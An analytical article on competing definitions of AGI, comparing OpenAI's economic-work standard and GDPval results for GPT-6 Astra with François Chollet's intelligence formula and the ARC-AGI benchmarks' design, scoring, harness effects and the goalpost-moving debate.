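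### The case for the companies

Companies sometimes use "AGI" with a definite meaning. The Charter's definition is still in force at OpenAI, and it would exclude even an impressive system if that system outperformed people at only a tenth of paid work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age that the Charter's definition contains a value judgement because it favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She adds that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions, and asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. This is a good reason not to treat the Charter's wording as a theory of intelligence, but a weaker reason not to track how well AI does paid work. Paid jobs are extremely varied, employers already have ways of noticing bad work,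 and a developer would struggle to train a model for every occupation just to do well on a test. People who don't care about the nature of intelligence also have good reason to want to know which jobs a machine can do.

Brockman's vagueness about dates is also defensible, because someone can decline to date a gradual change without evading the question. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all", and he told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces. Many real changes happen this way. A teacher, for example, can't name the day on which a child becomes fluent in a second language.

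But the teacher can still say what fluency involves, and can tell a child who can't ask for a glass of water from one who argues about the rules of a game. Someone describing a gradual change doesn't have to give a date for it, but should still give a standard. OpenAI could say, for instance, that the AGI era begins when its systems beat experienced workers at more than half the tasks in a large sample of jobs, and accept that it might take a year or two to confirm that this has happened.

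In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praised the mathematician Alan Turing for having "very smartly sidestepped" the question of what intelligence is. Turing instead proposed an operational definition, in which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. On AGI, Brockman asked whether a system "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", one that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. This describes an aim but leaves each listener to decide what to expect from a real AI.

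He used the word for more than promotion. When asked whether such systems would become uncontrollable, he brought up the AGI era and argued that safety, security and alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) now had to advance along with capability. A company that believes it is entering a more dangerous period has a reason to say so before everyone agrees on the definition of AGI. A list of the dangerous abilities would warn people better, and OpenAI published one for cybersecurity at the same launch.

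### What OpenAI published about paid work

OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in September 2025, bears directly on the Charter's definition. It consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or call it a tie. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* quotes the company as wanting such tests to ground discussion "in evidence rather than guesswork".

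For a while, OpenAI reported GDPval results at each launch. When it released GPT-5.5, it said that the model's work had won or tied in 84.9 percent of comparisons, against 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4. In July 2026 the company switched to GDPval-AA v2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 Sol model a rating of 1,747.8 on this version.

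Neither version of GDPval appears in the launch post for Astra. Tech Trenches could not find GDPval in the system card either, the document in which OpenAI reports on a model's abilities and risks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd for a company that defines AGI by economically valuable work, but added that it doesn't invalidate Astra's other results.

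Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test, the one closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI, and published the result on September 9. Astra, the model that prompted the welcome to the AGI era, scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a small gap, at which the lower-rated model should win about 44 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Anthropic's best models took about 60, so Astra may have done less work on each task rather than being less capable.

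OpenAI may have left out Astra's GDPval result because it was bad, but the launch post includes other results in which Astra loses. Astra's score there on the academic test Humanity's Last Exam is 57.2 percent, compared with 65.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trails Claude on Artificial Analysis's broad index of abilities. OpenAI may instead have thought GDPval was too close to saturation to be informative, since GPT-5.5 had already won or tied most of its comparisons.

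Other tests of professional work mostly favour Astra:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench-AA | The same, in Artificial Analysis's implementation | 69% | 60% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks in 55 fields | 59.3% | 53.6% | OpenAI |
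| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% | 65.7% | OpenAI |
| GDP.pdf | Reason over professional documents, meeting every criterion | 31% | 27% | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase | Work through multi-week projects with thousands of files | About 90 points higher than Sol | – | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce work from 44 occupations | About 45 points lower than Sol | – | Artificial Analysis |

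Astra's 90-point lead on AA-Briefcase means it should beat Sol about 63 percent of the time. The benchmark uses projects that last for weeks, which are more like a job than single tasks are, though Sol presented its work better. The two versions of AutomationBench show how much the details of a test matter, since Astra leads Sol by 23 percentage points in one and 9 in the other.

These scores show that Astra generally does better work than the previous model, but not whether it does better work than a person, which is the Charter's standard. The table gives no human score to compare with the 41.4 percent on business workflows, which could be far below what an office employee would manage or somewhat above it. Elo ratings have the same limitation when they only rank models against one another.

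The original GDPval compares models with people, so a result for Astra would have helped, but it would not have settled whether Astra was AGI. GPT-5.4 had already won or tied most of its comparisons, and OpenAI did not claim that it was AGI. A tie doesn't show that a model outperforms people, and the tasks are single assignments with clear instructions. An accountant also has to notice that a client's figures look wrong, ask about them, and remember the answer next year.

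## What does ARC-AGI measure, and what does it call AGI?

ARC-AGI compares machines directly with people, as GDPval does, but it uses puzzles and games that aren't part of anyone's job. François Chollet chose such tasks because he thinks skill at a familiar task, including paid work, is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in their own knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. His simplest example of the second method is a lookup table that pairs game situations with the right moves. For a new situation, it returns the move stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, since developers can generate as many situations as they like, but it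 would be useless at a different game.

Chollet saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

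Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it, and can presumably use the same ability to learn other things. But a machine may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of learning new things across a broad range of tasks.

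This is a direct objection to defining AGI by economically valuable work, as OpenAI does. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark. The foundation's overview of the tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, calls the economic definition a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Chollet accepts, however, that performance is the right measure when people only want the machine to do a particular task.

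### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skills. His formula, slightly simplified, is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ ( p × GD / (P + E) ) ]

GD, P and E are all fractions of the same thing, the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task well enough.

- P stands for priors, the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
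- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If a slow learner needs the same information again, it counts again, so E can be more than 1.
- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. It is the part of the program that is still missing when someone has both the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have handled the training examples perfectly.
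- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that people place on solving it.
- p is the probability of a particular course of training. The sum Σ covers only the courses that lead to a solution, so a system that succeeds half of the time gets roughly half the credit.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, although its program is longer. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest rule for past cases needs many changes to work on future ones.

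Suppose that two systems both learn to solve 90 percent of the problems in some new kind of puzzle, and that both succeed however the training goes. We can set the value of the task at 1. The other numbers are invented:

| | System A, already trained on many similar puzzles | System B, new to such puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors (P) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
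| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The two systems would tie on a leaderboard, but by the formula System B is 4.5 times as intelligent as System A on this task. System A's earlier training lowers its score in two ways, by raising its priors and by leaving less for it to work out. Chollet would then average the results over all the tasks in question.

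Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet hoped that researchers would find workable approximations. He offered the formula as a guide for research and said it was not the "one true" definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

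### Coloured grids: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In each task of the 2019 benchmark, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the answer's height and width (at most 30 cells each) and filling in every cell. In one task, a diagonal line grows until it meets a red obstacle and bounces off. In another, the answer is whichever object appears most often. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, although test-takers now get two attempts.

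Chollet wanted the tasks to require only "core knowledge", the basic assumptions that people are born with or acquire very early, according to a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. People expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, and some objects to pursue goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. A puzzle about a red square that slides into a blue one should not favour anyone, unlike a puzzle about the two meanings of "bank", which would favour English speakers.

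The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its tasks combine several rules or steps. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). People take several minutes over a typical task, compared with about 30 seconds in the first version.

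Developers could solve published tasks themselves and build the answers into their models, so the foundation keeps some tasks hidden. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models. These tasks could leak because the models run on their owners' computers. The foundation uses another 120 tasks, which are fully private, for its competition.

The human baseline for the first version came from only two people, who scored 97 and 98 percent on the private test. For the second version, the foundation tested 407 members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. When it says that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2, it means that at least two people solved each task. Overall, participants solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted.

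### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. AI systems receive a short prompt that includes the words "Your goal is to win", and human players get the same information. A player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess its goal and plan a way to reach it.

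The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they also made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 count correct answers, but ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The score for each level that the system finishes is:

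Level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The designers squared the ratio because half credit seemed too generous for taking twice as long. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum for a level at 1.15, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The equation in the report would allow scores up to about 1.32 because it applies the limit before squaring. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, applies the limit after squaring, as the methodology does.

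Later levels count for more, because the first one is an easy tutorial. Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 10 actions each. A system finishes the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, but never finishes the fifth. Its game score is (1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15, or about 32 percent. Using fewer actions could raise the score only to 67 percent, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. The final result is the average over all games.

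To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. Finishing the level after that point would earn a score of less than 4 percent for that level.

About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one player's lucky early choice could then set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. Switching to the median, together with raising the maximum score for each level, increased scores by about half a percentage point.

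Each level's human baseline counts only people who finished that level, so the standard is higher than it sounds. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. A typical person would therefore score well below 100 percent, even on the easier games. Shane Legg's minimal AGI has to match what people can typically do, so it would not need a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

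### How ARC became a benchmark of AGI

Chollet originally called the benchmark the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says that it was later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid "naming collisions with other AI benchmarks". The new name also attached the word AGI to every score, including the one in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. ARC Prize's history page uses the new name even for the original benchmark, saying that the 2019 paper introduced "ARC-AGI".

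In that paper, Chollet called it "conceptually unsound" to aim for AGI in an absolute sense, because every form of intelligence, including ours, is general only over some range of tasks. For instance, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple computer method at finding the longest. He described general intelligence as a spectrum and suggested comparing machines with people over the range of tasks that matter to people.

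The foundation was less cautious. Knoop and Chollet launched their prize in June 2024 partly to popularise "an objective measure of AGI progress", according to ARC Prize's announcement. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* that ARC-AGI measures generalisation on novel tasks, which they called "the essence of intelligence". In late 2025 ARC Prize wrote on its website that the benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". In its overview, the foundation describes it as the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence.

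Its answers to critics were more modest. The day after the launch, some had objected that beating ARC-AGI wouldn't matter, because machines had mastered many games without becoming useful for much else. ARC Prize (2024) replied that beating the benchmark was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. It said that any AGI would be able to do it, but that researchers would still have to build on the discovery that made it possible. This is a much weaker claim than that the benchmark measures general intelligence, since passing a test could be necessary for AGI even if the test didn't measure general intelligence.

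The foundation now defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Chollet and colleagues trace their definition to the 2019 paper. The emphasis on efficiency does come from that paper, but it did not specify the point at which a system becomes AGI.

A system could meet either this definition or OpenAI's without meeting the other. A system trained at enormous expense to do every existing job might meet OpenAI's definition by outperforming people at most paid work, but fail the foundation's because it couldn't learn a new job as quickly as a person. A system that could learn anything as quickly as a person, but hadn't yet learned any job, would meet only the foundation's definition.

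### What the score leaves out of the formula

The foundation doesn't calculate Chollet's formula for any system. Its tests deal with each part of the formula differently:

| Part of the formula | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Exact answers | Finished levels |
| Value of each task | Equal for all tasks | Higher for later levels |
| Priors | No measurement; the tasks should need only core knowledge | The same |
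| Experience | A few examples per task; earlier training doesn't count | Actions in the game; earlier training doesn't count |
| Generalisation difficulty | No measurement; the designers try to make each task new | The same, with a check for similar games |

The check for similar games comes closest to the mathematics. The designers look for a single program that solves two games and is at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions. If they find one, the games are probably too similar.

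The largest gap is in priors, the knowledge a test-taker starts with. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, because the comparison with people would be unfair. Language models have read a large part of the internet, so his rule seems to exclude every leading model on the leaderboard. The foundation could reply that the formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, and that facts about history or chemistry don't help solve a grid puzzle. That reply is sound as long as the models haven't practised on grid puzzles.

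AI models have probably trained on ARC data. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours the same way the benchmark does, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It adds that a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. Such a model would resemble System A in the example above. This kind of practice raises a system's score but lowers its intelligence according to the formula.

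ARC-AGI-3 measures experience, one part of the formula, better than the earlier versions did. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a more direct test would let the test-taker experiment and would count how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that by counting the actions taken in a game. But these actions are only the last part of a system's experience. A person and a model may both need 20 actions to finish a level, even if the model has already played a million similar games.

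The amount of reasoning a system does doesn't affect its score either. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle from the first version of the benchmark that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. Both would get full marks for it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, notes that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency, measured by cost, by a factor of over a thousand.

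Chollet's formula doesn't count computation either, so this is consistent with his theory. The foundation publishes the cost of each run beside the score.

### Does a high score predict anything else?

Psychologists call a test valid if success on it predicts success at other things. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of evidence for this among the weaknesses of his benchmark. He was hopeful because people who do well on IQ tests, which look rather similar, tend to do well at other mental tasks. But abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines, as with chess, so only studies of machines can show whether a high score on ARC-AGI predicts success at other tasks.

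Chollet and colleagues report that the entrants in the first competition, in 2020, together solved 49 percent of the private tasks, mostly by having computers try huge numbers of possible programs. About half of the test therefore didn't require the kind of reasoning it was supposed to measure. The designers chose the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 to resist this method.

In 2024, the foundation also predicted that a solution to ARC-AGI would, at a minimum, solve the problem of AI systems that users can't trust because they make things up or give inconsistent answers. Models have since scored close to the maximum on the first version, and they still make things up. The foundation might answer that these models didn't solve the benchmark in the way it intended, but in that case a high score alone doesn't show that a system has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

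*PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1. The test checks only whether a solver produces the right output grid, but someone who has understood a rule should also be able to use it in closely related problems. The paper therefore proposes testing whether a model has learned the rule as a reusable skill.

Other critics object to the whole approach. In *Arc Prize for AGI*, an online discussion that began with Park (2024), John Sowa called the prize a "phony competition" and said that nobody knows how to measure intelligence, only "test taking ability on artificially designed tests". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more narrowly that Chollet's approach risks defining AGI so tightly around one class of puzzle that the benchmark measures only aptitude for such puzzles. This fairly describes the test but not the definition, which covers any skill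 a human can acquire. Grids and small games are a tiny sample of those skills, which also include learning a language, calming an angry customer and noticing over several months that a business plan isn't working.

The foundation accepted much of this after GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly in one of its two test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation declined to call Astra AGI, and noted that it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the test would not prove AGI.

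It is also unclear whether a high score is necessary for AGI. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The same model had scored 0.4 percent on the semi-private games when ARC-AGI-3 came out. That low score may therefore have had a lot to do with how the games present information, and a system could be poor at reading grids but quick to learn most other things.

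The comparison isn't exact, because the public games are easier and some of their spatial logic can't be put into text. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also have evidence that models can read the grids well enough. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a variant of one game, but 97.1 percent when researchers gave the unchanged model specially designed software. On another game it scored zero with or without the software, so the way a game presents information can't explain every failure.

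## Why does the ARC-AGI target keep moving?

The ARC Prize Foundation has replaced its benchmark twice since Chollet published it in 2019, and it plans to do so again in early 2027. Both times, models that were doing well on the old version did very badly on the new one. Critics suspect that no machine will ever satisfy the foundation. The foundation answers that it looks for whatever AI still can't do, which changes as AI improves.

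### The scores since 2019

| Version | Launch | First scores | Saturation | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% for the winner of the 2020 contest | Above 90% by the end of 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 | Above 90% by July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% for the best model (standard harness) | 99.9% in September and 100% in November 2026 (provider adapter); not yet saturated with the standard harness | ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027 |

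Scores on the first version initially rose slowly. Chollet and colleagues point out that the best score was still around 34 percent in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. The top score in the 2024 contest was 53 percent. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. o3 scored 75.7 percent within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5 percent with far more computation.

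A few months later, o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The two results are not quite comparable, because OpenAI had by then released a different version of o3 that used less computation than the December one. But the released version still solved about half of ARC-AGI-1, so most of the drop came from the new test.

Models then caught up again. In December 2025 the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025). ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores on all three versions, lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November.

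The foundation also runs a yearly contest whose entries must run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the large commercial models. The 2025 winner solved 24.03 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A year later Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, solved 91.25 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent target, and *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

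Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these offline scores, because the private tasks never reach an AI company's computers. The entrants could still have practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model each write and test programs that might solve the puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than a single discovery. A year earlier, the foundation had concluded that reaching high accuracy on these puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem.

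Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster, but they depend on the harness, the software around the model during the test. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

| Date in 2026 | System | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Standard | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
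| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Provider adapter | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs, contest winner | The team's own, offline | 72.56% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch figure, and Faisal gives the contest result and GPT-6.2's standard score. The other scores come from ARC Prize. Its results table doesn't name the harness, but Fable 5.2's 97.72 percent almost certainly comes from the adapter, because secondary reports put the model's standard score at around 80 percent, though their exact figures differ.

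Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. That comparison mixes two harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits of its own coverage. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in less than two months.

### What a failure shows

The foundation's stated goal is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. If AI systems fail a benchmark, they still fall short of AGI. Once they can pass it, the foundation looks for other tasks they can't do, which doesn't change the meaning of "AGI". Passing one benchmark is only weak evidence that a system has no other gaps.

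Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for ARC-AGI-3, applied this reasoning to the new test in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview article from the spring of 2026. He said saturating the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI exists, but that while it is unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, similarly said that people can solve these games and AI can't, so AGI doesn't exist yet. He added that this claim could be falsified.

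Only part of Kamradt's claim is falsifiable in this way. About five months later, Astra falsified his statement that AI can't do these problems, at least with the adapter. That removed his reason for saying that AGI doesn't exist, but solving the problems can't by itself support the claim that AGI does exist.

Concluding that a model is not AGI because it fails the test assumes that any AGI would pass, which is doubtful when scores are neither very low nor very high. People who tried the public games completed them in only 42 percent of attempts, so requiring a perfect score would exclude most people too. This hardly mattered when every model scored under 1 percent, but it matters for GPT-6.2, which scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under those conditions, so by its reasoning the gap is still open, even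 though a typical person might not score 70.3 percent.

The low scores at each launch are also partly due to the design. The designers want tasks that people can do and AI can't, and they rework any game that the human testers can't beat. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) describes the series as a perpetual measure of the largest remaining gap. Scores on such a test help identify what AI needs to improve, but they shouldn't be read as a measure of its overall ability.

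### Chollet's stopping rule

In December 2024, just after o3 did very well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet still did not think AGI had arrived. He wrote that people will know it is here when it becomes impossible to create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". A year later, the foundation said its method was to keep improving its benchmarks in response to AI progress until this gap between humans and AI had shrunk to zero.

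Nobody can check every task that someone might devise, so Chollet's condition can't be proven to hold. A boat inspector can't prove that there is no leak either, but she signs the certificate once a competent search has found nothing. Chollet's rule could work the same way if the foundation fixed the size of the search in advance. For example, it could give a dozen designers a year to devise tasks, and agree to accept the result if AI managed every task that ordinary people found easy. Shane Legg's proposal for testing AGI already limits the search to a month or two by a team with access to the system. Chollet's rule sets no limit, so someone who doubts that AGI exists can always ask for a longer search.

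There is some evidence that gaps between human and AI performance are getting harder to find. Models took about six years to pass 90 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and no more than 16 months on ARC-AGI-2. Astra took about five months on ARC-AGI-3, though only with the provider adapter. The tests also take more work to design. Kamradt said the foundation had to hire eleven game developers to make ARC-AGI-3, and it tested the games on about 500 members of the public.

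The rule could still be too strict, because a machine might have a blind spot that has little to do with intelligence. Donkers recalls when AI couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". He blames missing training data, but another likely cause is that language models receive text in chunks rather than as separate letters. A system that could do every office job but still struggled with spelling would fail Chollet's rule. People have blind spots too, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal to us if the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward, while a program that measures pixels would find them equal.

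In practice the rule could also be too lenient. The foundation's human testers worked in 90-minute sessions, so its tasks have to fit into that time. A system might do everything an ordinary person can do in 90 minutes and still be unable to run a small shop for a year. As worded, the rule would allow a year-long task, but the foundation has to try every task on several people and could hardly afford one that long.

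### Is this moving the goalposts?

Critics can first point to the foundation's own publicity, which from 2024 on presented the benchmark as a measure of progress towards AGI. Others repeated the idea. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* says that for years people saw ARC as nearly insurmountable for AI and as a true test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Anyone who believed this in 2024 could reasonably expect a score above 90 percent to settle some of the debate about progress towards AGI.

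People also have an older habit of discounting whatever machines have just learned to do. Many thought chess required real intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion, and then they dismissed it as mere calculation. Peter Voss said the intelligence in Deep Blue's chess belonged to its engineers. Donkers gave a different reason in 2026: "Sure, AI can play chess, there's lots of data for that." He was talking about language models, so he and Voss don't contradict each other. But if people always find a new reason to dismiss what machines can do, the reasons they give probably aren't what convinced them.

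The foundation has also sometimes explained successes away. In December 2025 it wrote that models were probably "overfitting" on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning they had learned the peculiarities of these puzzles from similar ones in their training data. It couldn't tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped. There was some evidence of overfitting, since Gemini had used ARC's colour code without being prompted to. But the foundation raised this objection just as models started to do well.

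The timing of the replacements is evidence against the charge that the foundation moves the goalposts once models pass its tests. In December 2025 the foundation wrote that it had concentrated on ARC-AGI-3 for the past six months, so it was building the new test around the middle of that year, when leading models still failed almost every task in ARC-AGI-2. It released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and announced at the launch that it would publish a new version every year up to the fifth. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called both older versions "effectively saturated" by then, but no model had yet reached 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

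If the foundation was already planning versions 4 and 5 when every model was scoring below 1 percent on version 3, it had decided in advance that passing version 3 wouldn't be enough. That would count against it only if it had told people otherwise. It hadn't, and its caveats went back to the day after the 2024 launch.

The new tests also found real weaknesses, which suggests that the foundation wasn't simply inventing excuses. Models that did well on one version did badly on the next. o3 fell to 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and models that could solve most of ARC-AGI-2 could do almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt said that they often mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and stuck to that assumption. A Google researcher found that Gemini had mistaken one game for an old Activision tennis game. The foundation also studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's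 Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the same kinds of error recurred and explained why both models stayed below 1 percent.

It is less certain that the models themselves lacked the ability. By July 2026, Zeng and colleagues had reached 99 percent on the public games with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They did not change the models, but had them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, but ordinary software could evidently supply part of what was missing.

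To judge the charge, it helps to separate what the foundation and Chollet have said about the meaning of AGI, about the test, and about what a score on the test shows.

| Date | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Aiming for AGI in an absolute sense is "conceptually unsound" | Meaning of AGI |
| June 2024 | Beating the benchmark is "necessary, but not sufficient" | What a score shows |
| December 2024 | AGI is here when nobody can create tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" | Meaning of AGI, in practice |
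| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 will be "the first major format change" since 2019 | The test |
| September 2026 | AGI can acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | Meaning of AGI |
| September 2026 | Saturating ARC-AGI-3 is not "proof of achieving AGI" | What a score shows |

The test has changed a lot, from grids to games, but the statements about what a score shows have hardly changed since June 2024. In 2019, Chollet tied intelligence to efficient learning but didn't say at what point a system becomes AGI. He has kept to that view of intelligence, and a comparison with people was later added to the meaning of AGI. The addition made the standard clearer, and it can't have raised the threshold, because there was none before.

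So the foundation didn't promise that a high score would mean AGI. A fairer complaint is that it put "AGI" in the benchmark's name and "general intelligence" on its website, while the caveats were harder to find. The foundation also has an interest in the outcome, because its contests and much of the attention it gets depend on there being a test that AI fails.

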